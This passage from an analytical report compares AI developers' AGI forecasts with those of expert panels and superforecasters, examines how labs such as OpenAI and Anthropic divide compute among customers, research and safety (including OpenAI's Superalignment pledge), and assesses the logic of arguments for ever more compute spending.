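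The answer also depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's May figure reportedly rises above 90 per cent if it includes scripts and experiments that engineers never merge. The company could truthfully report that figure, the one for merged code, or the one for the Claude Code team alone.

Even an accurate figure of 90 per cent can overstate how much of engineers' own coding AI has replaced. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day by hand still does, and Claude adds another 700, Claude's share is 87.5 per cent even though the engineer writes as much as before. Anthropic's engineers say they have mostly moved to directing and reviewing, so that isn't what happened there, but the percentage could be the same in either case. The company also warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold rise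 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If applied to the whole software industry, Amodei's forecast did not come true on time, but anyone who dismissed it would have missed an enormous change inside Anthropic. The fairest verdict is that he generalised from Anthropic to everyone else and was somewhat early even about Anthropic. That mistake is easy to make when surrounded by early adopters, and it is also convenient for someone who sells the tool. Cherny generalised in a similar way in January 2026, when he predicted that most of the industry would see figures like his "in the coming months".

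### What people with less at stake expected

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public in repeated rounds since June 2025. Superforecasters are people who proved unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The experts gave their answers some thought, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the project. Some of them work in industry. In the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 of the 277 experts were industry professionals.

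For its AGI question, the institute added conditions to the demanding definition described earlier. The system must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

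In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

The "if" makes the dates look earlier than they are. Multiplying the two expert answers gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Altman's date of January 2029 is about thirty years before the even-chance date. Some of the gap must come from differing definitions of AGI, since a system could do what skilled people in important jobs do and still fail in a few occupations.

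Since 2016, AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers the simpler question of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly the same wording as earlier rounds, so the answers are comparable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, gives the median dates as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. AI Impacts didn't publish the December 2024 answers until September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old.

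If forecasters are using all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise next. These medians moved earlier three times in a row, by 2, 12 and 5 years. That suggests the researchers were slow to adjust, although there were only three revisions and different people answered each time. Musk's deadlines have moved later, from 2025 to 2027.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round's figures on extinction. The large gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations has also persisted. In the latest round, respondents' date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years after their date for machines being able to do every task. An occupation is presumably made of tasks, so the two answers can't both be right unless respondents were imagining quite different things. Only about 10 per cent of the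 researchers invited responded, and they may have been the ones with the strongest views.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and be scored on their accuracy, defines its tests for AGI in advance. The harder version includes having a robot assemble a model car from instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on tests of this kind have moved from about fifty years away to about five. A system could pass such tests and still be poor at many jobs, so these forecasts should be earlier than the expert panel's. But most people on Metaculus aren't raising money for data centres, and their dates are close to Altman's. A near date therefore isn't a reliable sign that the forecaster has a financial interest. It may reflect enthusiasm for AI, since Metaculus users choose which questions to answer.

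### The argument over the panel's wording

One question in the institute's first report drew detailed criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. It offered slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that respondents who expected less progress had no option to choose, and that calling this much progress "slow" could push everyone's answers upwards.

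One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the scenario that best matched their view, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. This is a fair defence of the slow option, but it doesn't address the concern about anchoring. Only a second version of the question, in which the slowest scenario involved less progress, could show how much the labels mattered.

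The critic also noticed that the institute had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 but had reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is barely confident of it. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid".

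The correction was right, but it doesn't affect the AGI dates, because for those the institute asked directly for the probability that a majority of the panel would agree. Wording can still change forecasts greatly. In an earlier study by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of unlikely events beside the question.

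### Where outsiders were too slow

The panel has underestimated progress on programming tests, the opposite of what one would expect if the scenario labels pushed people's forecasts upwards. In late 2025 the institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

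The forecast missed by only about three problems. The test had 15, so 14 per cent is about two problems and 33 per cent is five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems had solved. The experts also disagreed with the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters, who expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

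The institute had already found that domain experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests, of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. In spring 2026 it asked experts to forecast the longest programming task that an AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

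Outsiders have been revising their forecasts in response. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, where electricity is an 8, superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. Experts' average rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06. In a 2022 tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, superforecasters gave a median date of 2081 for AGI. That tournament defined AGI's arrival by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed, so the comparison with 2047 is loose, but the different wording is unlikely to explain all of the 34-year difference.

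Not every group of outsiders underestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey may know more about benchmarks than a panel of economists and policy researchers does. They may also lean towards expecting fast progress, which would have helped them in 2025 but could make their forecasts less accurate in a slower year.

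Even outsiders who already expected fast progress underestimated revenue, the subject investors most want to hear about. This is some evidence against the view that developers exaggerate everything.

A few of the developers' predictions only appear to clash with the panel's. Altman has said that "ten-person, billion-dollar companies" are coming "pretty soon". When the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to him that two or three people with AI would run such a company in about two and a half years, Altman said AI could do it sooner. The institute asked the panel when there would be three companies, each worth $10 billion and with no more than five employees, and the median expert forecast was the end of 2032. Both forecasts could be right, because Altman was talking about one company worth a tenth as much.

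### Developers' staff and academics

Altman and Amodei speak for companies, and their researchers may disagree with them. The best test would be to ask the same question of people who do similar work inside and outside the frontier developers. The AI Impacts survey can't provide this comparison, because it samples people who publish at leading conferences and journals, and the big developers now publish less there. AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers' in an older collection of predictions, but that collection came from before today's companies took shape.

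Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier developers, and nine were academics. Most people in both groups expected AI to move from helping with code to doing research by itself, but the academics were more sceptical that progress would then become explosive.

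Developers' staff have shares and careers that depend on fast progress, so incentives could explain their answers. But they had also seen unreleased models and internal results that the academics hadn't, and they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found by searching for phrases such as "intelligence explosion". Five of the nine academics were doctoral students. The interviews also didn't produce comparable AGI dates.

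Forecasters outside the laboratories are also sceptical about explosive progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon progress three times as fast as it did in 2018–2024, making six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20 per cent among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8 per cent among superforecasters. METR later estimated a speed-up of about twofold over a year for Anthropic, which is less than threefold but makes 8 per cent look low.

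In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A few weeks later, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five.

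Most respondents disagreed that AGI had arrived, but about two thirds thought that it had or would within five years. Over half also said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 per cent must have held both views, expecting either that the breakthrough was close or that it had already happened. The poll was small, and it defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than the institute's test. The difference between its answers and 2050 is therefore not good evidence of a change of mind.

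### Early forecasts fail first

As of 2026, several developers are known to have forecast AGI-like systems too early, and nobody is known to have forecast them too late. That would be true even if the developers had no bias, because a forecast of AGI by 2025 can be proven wrong once 2025 ends, while a forecast of 2050 can be proven too late only if AGI arrives sooner.

Anyone who counts only the forecasts that have already failed is assuming, without argument, that AGI is still decades away. If AGI arrives in 2029, on a definition that everyone accepts, Musk's forecast of the end of 2025 will have been about four years too early, and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 will have been 21 years too late. If it arrives in 2050, the panel will have been exactly right and Musk will have been 25 years too early.

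Forecasts of test scores have the opposite problem. A forecast for 2030 that was too low is exposed as soon as a model beats it, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. The outsiders' worst benchmark forecasts are therefore easier to identify than their best ones, just as the developers' worst AGI forecasts are.

People also remember striking forecasts. If an unbiased executive made twenty predictions and half were too early, a journalist could pick five of the early ones and make the executive look biased. The table above has some of this problem, because a dull, accurate prediction about next quarter's model rarely becomes well known. To measure bias, someone would have to record every forecast a leader made over several years before knowing any of the outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts, including outsiders' forecasts, among the main weaknesses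 of the whole field.

Outsiders' incentives can also bias their forecasts. Philanthropists worried about AI's dangers have funded both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, and a late date would make work on those dangers seem less urgent. Superforecasters have a reputation for caution to protect, and academics whose field is moving into private laboratories may be reluctant to predict those laboratories' success. These incentives are weaker than a founder's shareholding, and they don't all push forecasts in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

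Outsiders have often expected near-term progress to be slower than it was, so part of the twenty-odd years between Altman's date and 2050 probably comes from their errors and shouldn't be attributed to money. Musk's record is good evidence that his forecasts are too early. The AGI forecasts of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei haven't come due yet. The next dates to check are Musk's at the end of 2027, OpenAI's goal of a fully automated AI researcher in March 2028, and Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029.

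## How developers divide compute and choose research priorities

Developers act on their forecasts every time they decide what to run on their chips. A chip can't run a model for a customer and run an experiment at the same time, so customer use, experiments, final training runs and safety research compete for the same machines.

A developer can't quickly get much more compute. Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When demand exceeds that capacity, it buys more on short-term contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company as saying that this short-term compute "currently costs significantly more", and reports that it was the main reason for the third-quarter operating loss. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the short-term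 purchases at $5 billion.

### What the last chip is worth

A company gets the most from a fixed stock of chips when the last chip assigned to each use adds the same value. If the last chip serving customers earns $3 an hour, and one more chip for experiments would add $5 an hour to the value of future models, the company should move chips from customers to experiments until the two values are equal. The values eventually meet because a sensible company runs its most promising experiments first and drops its least profitable customers first.

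Suppose a developer has 100 chips to divide among several uses. For simplicity, let the next chip in any use add a value of w/x, where x is the number of chips already in that use and w is how much the use matters to the developer. If the developer divides its chips in proportion to w, the next chip adds the same value in every use.

Suppose serving customers is worth 48 to a developer, and the revenue arrives at once. A lead over rivals in capability would be worth 96 if the developer had it today, but the benefit will take years to arrive and a rival may take the lead first, so the developer values it at half that, 48. Safety research is worth 20 to the world, but the developer gets only a fifth of that benefit, 4, because most of the people an accident would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and rivals can copy any method it publishes.

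| Use | Value to the developer | Chips the developer assigns | Value to the world | Chips if the developer counted everyone's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 48 | 48 | 48 | about 41 |
| Research and training | 48 | 48 | 48 | about 41 |
| Safety research | 4 | 4 | 20 | about 17 |

With 4 chips on safety, another would be worth 5 to the world but only 1 to the developer, the same as a chip used elsewhere, so the developer has no reason to move one. Safety therefore gets about a quarter of the chips it would get if the company counted everyone's benefit. This can happen even if nobody at the company has lied and everyone there agrees about how dangerous AI is.

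The table probably overstates the value of research and training, because part of the value of a lead comes from taking customers from rivals, which benefits the company but not the world. Excluding that part would justify giving safety even more than 17 chips.

A company's legal form can change which interests its directors may consider. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh profit, the company's public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Directors who gave those people's interests full weight would assign 17 chips to safety. But the duty doesn't specify weights, so directors who assigned 4 could also say they had balanced the interests.

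Real chips are less interchangeable than these, since a final training run needs many thousands of them for weeks or months. Anthropic comes fairly close to the simple case because it treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Anthropic wrote its own scheduling software to assign work to chips by cost and performance. It also reports that Anthropic admits in the prospectus that suppliers who are also investors may have conflicts of interest that could affect which work gets priority.

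### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for answering users' requests. The estimate is based mostly on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The figures are rough because the documents included projections for the last months of the year, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

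Only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute went to final training runs for released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual by studying MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research budgets when they listed in Hong Kong. They estimated how much computation each released model needed and what renting the chips to do it would cost. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

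The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model and drops to about 12 per cent without it. All three developers spent most of the money on trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models they never released. Outsiders who infer a company's priorities from its published models therefore see only a small part of its research. These estimates also don't show how much went to long-term research and how much to features that could be sold within months.

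By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research's share had fallen, but spending on it had not. Another Epoch AI article puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion.

Tom's Hardware made similar estimates from Anthropic's prospectus. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27 per cent went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

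| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users, including free ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The two companies moved in opposite directions, although both told the public that transformative AI was close. This suggests that their views about AGI don't fully explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the periods differ and Anthropic's first column includes engineers using Claude to do their jobs.

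Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to divide its compute, or how much goes to training as opposed to research, and the other developers reveal even less. Only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Google doesn't reveal how it shares its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products, so Epoch's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Neither Epoch's estimates nor the Tom's Hardware breakdown includes a separate figure for safety.

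### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. Less than a year later, both had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

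Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company's Superalignment team never got anything close to 20 per cent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that Superalignment's was far smaller than promised. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but these sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

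Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been members of the team, who would have wanted more chips. Companies that are short of compute refuse most teams' requests fairly often. But OpenAI had made a public promise to this team, and it didn't respond to Kahn's questions. In 2026 the New Yorker reported a figure of 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The magazine may have spoken to some of the same people, so its report may not be fully independent.

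Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman, whom OpenAI soon rehired. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its chips, then stopped taking part in its work. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that source is right, OpenAI was neglecting its pledge even when a co-founder was there to defend it, and the dispute over Altman explains much less of the shortage.

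The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it in the final year. OpenAI could have given the team very little in 2023 and 2024 and still claimed that it intended to keep the pledge by 2027, but that claim became much harder to defend once it disbanded the team.

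The words "secured to date" also limited the promise to chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the earlier figure is 20,600 chips, or about 1.2 per cent of the later one. OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger. Even so, and even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, it would have covered only a small fraction of the company's compute by the end of 2025.

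After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and put much less emphasis on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful ones safe. A developer receives a larger share of the benefit from testing its own models than from theoretical work, because the tests also prevent embarrassing failures and lawsuits. In the terms of the example, it might receive half of the benefit instead of a fifth. OpenAI's transfer of engineers to security work after the Hugging Face attack fits this pattern.

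The change may also have been good for safety, since researchers can learn things from a real model that they can't learn from theory. But work on systems that don't exist yet has no customers and is the most likely to lose out when chips are divided each quarter. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

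Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic gives safety a bigger share than OpenAI did. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic had a reason to do this, because prospective shareholders would see such spending as money they wouldn't get back. When it recruits safety researchers, it has an incentive to emphasize that willingness instead.

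A published percentage would not show how much of its compute a developer devotes to safety research unless it also defined the term. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer could double its reported safety compute by reclassifying such work as safety research.

Some safety measures cost a developer less when compute is short. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Cutting those customers off would free chips, and Anthropic could have sold much of that capacity to others because it had more demand than it could serve.

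### How a near date changes the research agenda

A forecast that AGI is near changes how a developer divides its chips, because it makes a lead in capability look more urgent. In the example, the developer halved the value of a lead because the payoff was years away. Suppose its executives come to believe that AGI is almost here and count the lead at its full value of 96. They would now assign about 32 chips to customers, 65 to research and training, and 3 to safety, which is one fewer for safety than before even though they value safety no less.

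Executives who expect AGI soon may also expect its dangers soon. If that doubles the value they place on safety, safety's share rises to about 5 chips. A short timeline can therefore raise or lower safety spending, depending on whether executives worry more about an accident or about a rival building AGI first.

A company that expects AGI soon has more reason to favour research that could speed up its other work. For example, it might expect automated researchers to arrive in two years and complete a five-year human research project in six months. By waiting for them, it would get the result in two and a half years. Starting now would save time only if the early work helped the automated researchers. But if they take ten years to arrive, a company that waits gets the result after ten and a half years instead of five. A mistaken forecast can therefore delay slow research by years, even if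 the company thinks the research is worth doing.

OpenAI's safety research followed this logic as early as 2023. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of compute to have it do much of the work. OpenAI later applied the idea to AI research as a whole, setting goals of building an automated research intern and a fully automated AI researcher. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as relying on the same idea.

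Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. When Claude does an engineer's work, Anthropic pays for compute instead of wages. Some of the rise in Anthropic's research share may therefore come from Claude doing engineering work, rather than from a decision to run more experiments.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario by forecasters who expected very fast progress, projects that the leading company would use 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments, 20 per cent to generate artificial training data, and only 5 to 10 per cent to run the AI researchers themselves. Training runs and outside customers would get smaller shares, but each would still use more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024. The projection depends on assumptions about automation, and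 no developer has published a similar split.

Slower lines of research don't always need many chips. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 copies of Claude searched datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. The copies used 210 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure usage. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest price Sacra lists for Anthropic's models, a customer would have paid about $10,500. A company that dropped such work because it expected AGI soon would save scientists' time and laboratory space more than compute.

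How a developer uses its chips can also show how seriously it takes its own forecasts. SpaceX said in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training its Grok 5 model at one of its data centres while renting capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. That figure has since more than doubled. Someone who was sure of Musk's forecast for the end of 2027, and thought the first company to get there would win nearly everything, would be reluctant to rent chips to a rival.

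Musk may think that coming first matters less than that. SpaceX's AI division was also losing money and may have had more chips than it could use well. SpaceX can end the agreements with 90 days' notice from early 2027, so it could take the chips back if it thought the race was nearly over. Renting out the chips is still better evidence of what Musk expects than another interview, because it gives a competitor something valuable.

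### Whether AGI should be the goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that researchers shouldn't organise their field around AGI. It describes six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people think they share a goal because they use the same word for different things. Another is the "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of money, circumstances or luck, rather than for having the most scientific or social merit. A third, "generality debt", is the habit of putting off hard decisions about what a system is for by saying that it will be able to do everything.

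The last of these is the most directly relevant to compute. A team trying to detect a particular cancer knows what data it needs, when it has succeeded and how many chips the goal justifies, while a team trying to build a general system can always find a use for more chips. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals instead. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

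That alternative is even vaguer than AGI, and it wouldn't help a manager decide between two experiments. The case for specific goals is stronger. Its main weakness is that general models have proved useful for many specific tasks, often without being designed for them. Anthropic, for example, didn't need a separate programme for each kind of office work its customers now give to Claude. The proposal also concerns what researchers should aim at, so a chief executive could accept all of it and still train large general models because they sell.

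Defenders of the developers can go further and argue that customer demand, rather than beliefs about AGI, explains most of how companies divide their compute. OpenAI's figures support this, since the share going to users grew from about a quarter to a half in one year. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, probably because strong market pressure kept it from taking the time to use more. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand even with record spending.

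Anthropic's figures look like a counterexample. It gave at least two thirds of its compute to research, training and internal use while customers were asking for more than it could supply. Each dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in about $6.80 of revenue on average, though the next customer might have paid less. But if Anthropic was dividing its chips sensibly, it must have valued the last chip it gave to research at least as much as the revenue that chip could have earned from customers.

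Competition would justify a large research budget at Anthropic even if the company didn't expect AGI until 2080. Sacra describes customers switching between Claude and OpenAI's models as new versions come out, so a company that stopped improving its models could lose much of its revenue within a year or two. Anthropic also gave up about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters through price cuts and discounts. Heavy spending on research that couldn't help any product for several years would be better evidence that a developer believes in AGI, but no developer publishes how much it spends on such research.

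Belief in a transformative future better explains how developers could afford so much compute in the first place. Huxiu calculates that compute cost Anthropic 1,056 per cent of its revenue in 2023 and 160 per cent in 2025. Investors paid for most of it in 2023 and much of it in 2025, based on what they hoped later models would earn. By the second quarter of 2026, the company was spending 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026).

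Huxiu gives 48 per cent for the first half of 2026, but its dollar figures work out at 55 per cent. The ratio rose to about 58 per cent in the third quarter, when Anthropic was buying expensive short-term compute. By then, revenue covered the company's current compute bill, including research, but not all of its other costs. It did not yet cover the much larger amounts of compute that Anthropic had committed to buy.

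## Arguments for more compute that rest on more compute

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, totaled $900.9 billion by November 2026, according to Observer. The company will have to pay much of this out of revenue from models that the compute helps it build. Critics often call this kind of reasoning circular, but they use the word for three different things, only one of which is a logical error.

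### What "circular" can mean

An argument that assumes its conclusion gives doubters no reason to change their minds. For example, anyone who doubts the conclusion of "This company is a good investment because it will earn its investors a lot of money" also doubts the premise. The company may still be a good investment, but the argument doesn't help show whether it is.

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because people believe it. A healthy bank can fail because its depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Moore's Law, the observation that chips kept improving at a steady rate, worked this way for decades. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted rate. People who believed the forecast weren't reasoning badly, but their belief could only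 help because the physics allowed better chips.

In an ordinary growth loop, returns from one investment fund the next. A baker uses the profits from one oven to buy a second. This is sound as long as each oven earns more than it costs, and the baker can check the accounts before buying a third.

An argument for more compute is self-referential if its premises depend on having bought more compute. Such an argument can still be sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Even a sound argument can be open-ended, meaning that it supports another purchase without establishing how much compute would be enough.

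### Better models pay for more chips

The commercial argument is a growth loop:

1. More compute lets a developer build better models and serve more customers.
2. Better models and more capacity bring in more revenue.
3. The extra revenue is greater than the cost of the extra compute.
4. The next purchase will work out the same way, so the developer should buy more.

OpenAI's funding announcements rely on the first two premises. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relays Reuters' account of the draft, also reports that new releases drive usage and revenue.

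Until the middle of 2026, Anthropic's accounts supported the argument. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Revenue in that quarter was 1,368 per cent higher than a year earlier, while compute costs were 300 per cent higher.

Those ratios are averages, but whether to buy more compute depends on what the latest purchases earned. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion and its compute costs by about $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue, well below the second-quarter average of $2.08. This suggests that the averages made new compute look more profitable than it was. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, though, because some of that compute went into research that may raise revenue later,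 and Anthropic bought some of it at high short-term prices.

A company can profit from buying more compute even as returns fall, as long as each purchase brings in more than it costs, including the staff and other expenses that come with it. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, set too strict a test when he told Observer that each new dollar Anthropic spends on compute has to earn more than the last one did.

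The second premise becomes weaker when competitors buy compute too. If two developers both double their compute and improve their models equally, neither can charge more than the other, and customers get most of the benefit. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) argues that AI risks becoming a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price. The Paypers (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might cut them further. OpenAI said the cuts increased usage, so they may have paid for themselves. But a developer that charges less needs more chips to earn each dollar.

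Customers also need a return on what they spend. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo as saying that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Yet Anthropic's established business customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier. Both can be true if companies are buying AI because they expect it to pay off later. In that case, part of Anthropic's revenue depends on its customers' forecasts as well as its own.

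The fourth premise has the least support. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its customers haven't committed to spending nearly as much. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue and that many large clients had no long-term contract. PitchBook (2026) estimated that justifying the company's May valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is five to six and a half times the annualized third-quarter rate, and investors paid a higher price in November.

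The revenue argument was sound for most of what Anthropic had bought by mid-2026. It also justifies buying more for as long as the purchases pay for themselves. But Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must commit to the next purchase before it knows how the last one turned out.

### AGI will repay any outlay

A developer whose revenue doesn't cover its compute can appeal to a later and much larger return:

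1. AGI will be worth more than anything else a company could build.
2. The company that builds it will collect enough of that value to repay its investors.
3. More compute makes AGI more likely, or brings it closer.
4. Almost no amount of spending on compute is therefore too much.

The clearest example is Altman's 2019 "soft promise" that AGI would work out how to repay OpenAI's investors. The promise assumes its conclusion, because AGI could find a way to repay them only if one existed. Altman may have been describing the plan honestly, but he gave investors who doubted they would be repaid no new reason to believe it.

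Later versions of the argument include a market size. Anthropic pointed investors to the $40 trillion value of the world's knowledge work, and Mint reports that SpaceX had earlier told its own investors about a $28.5 trillion market. If those markets overlap, the two companies can't both collect the same money. The value of the work is also a poor guide to what an AI company could charge for it, because competition between several companies with AGI would push prices down. If AI did a $50,000 job for $5,000, the employer would save $45,000 and the developer would receive a tenth of the old wage.

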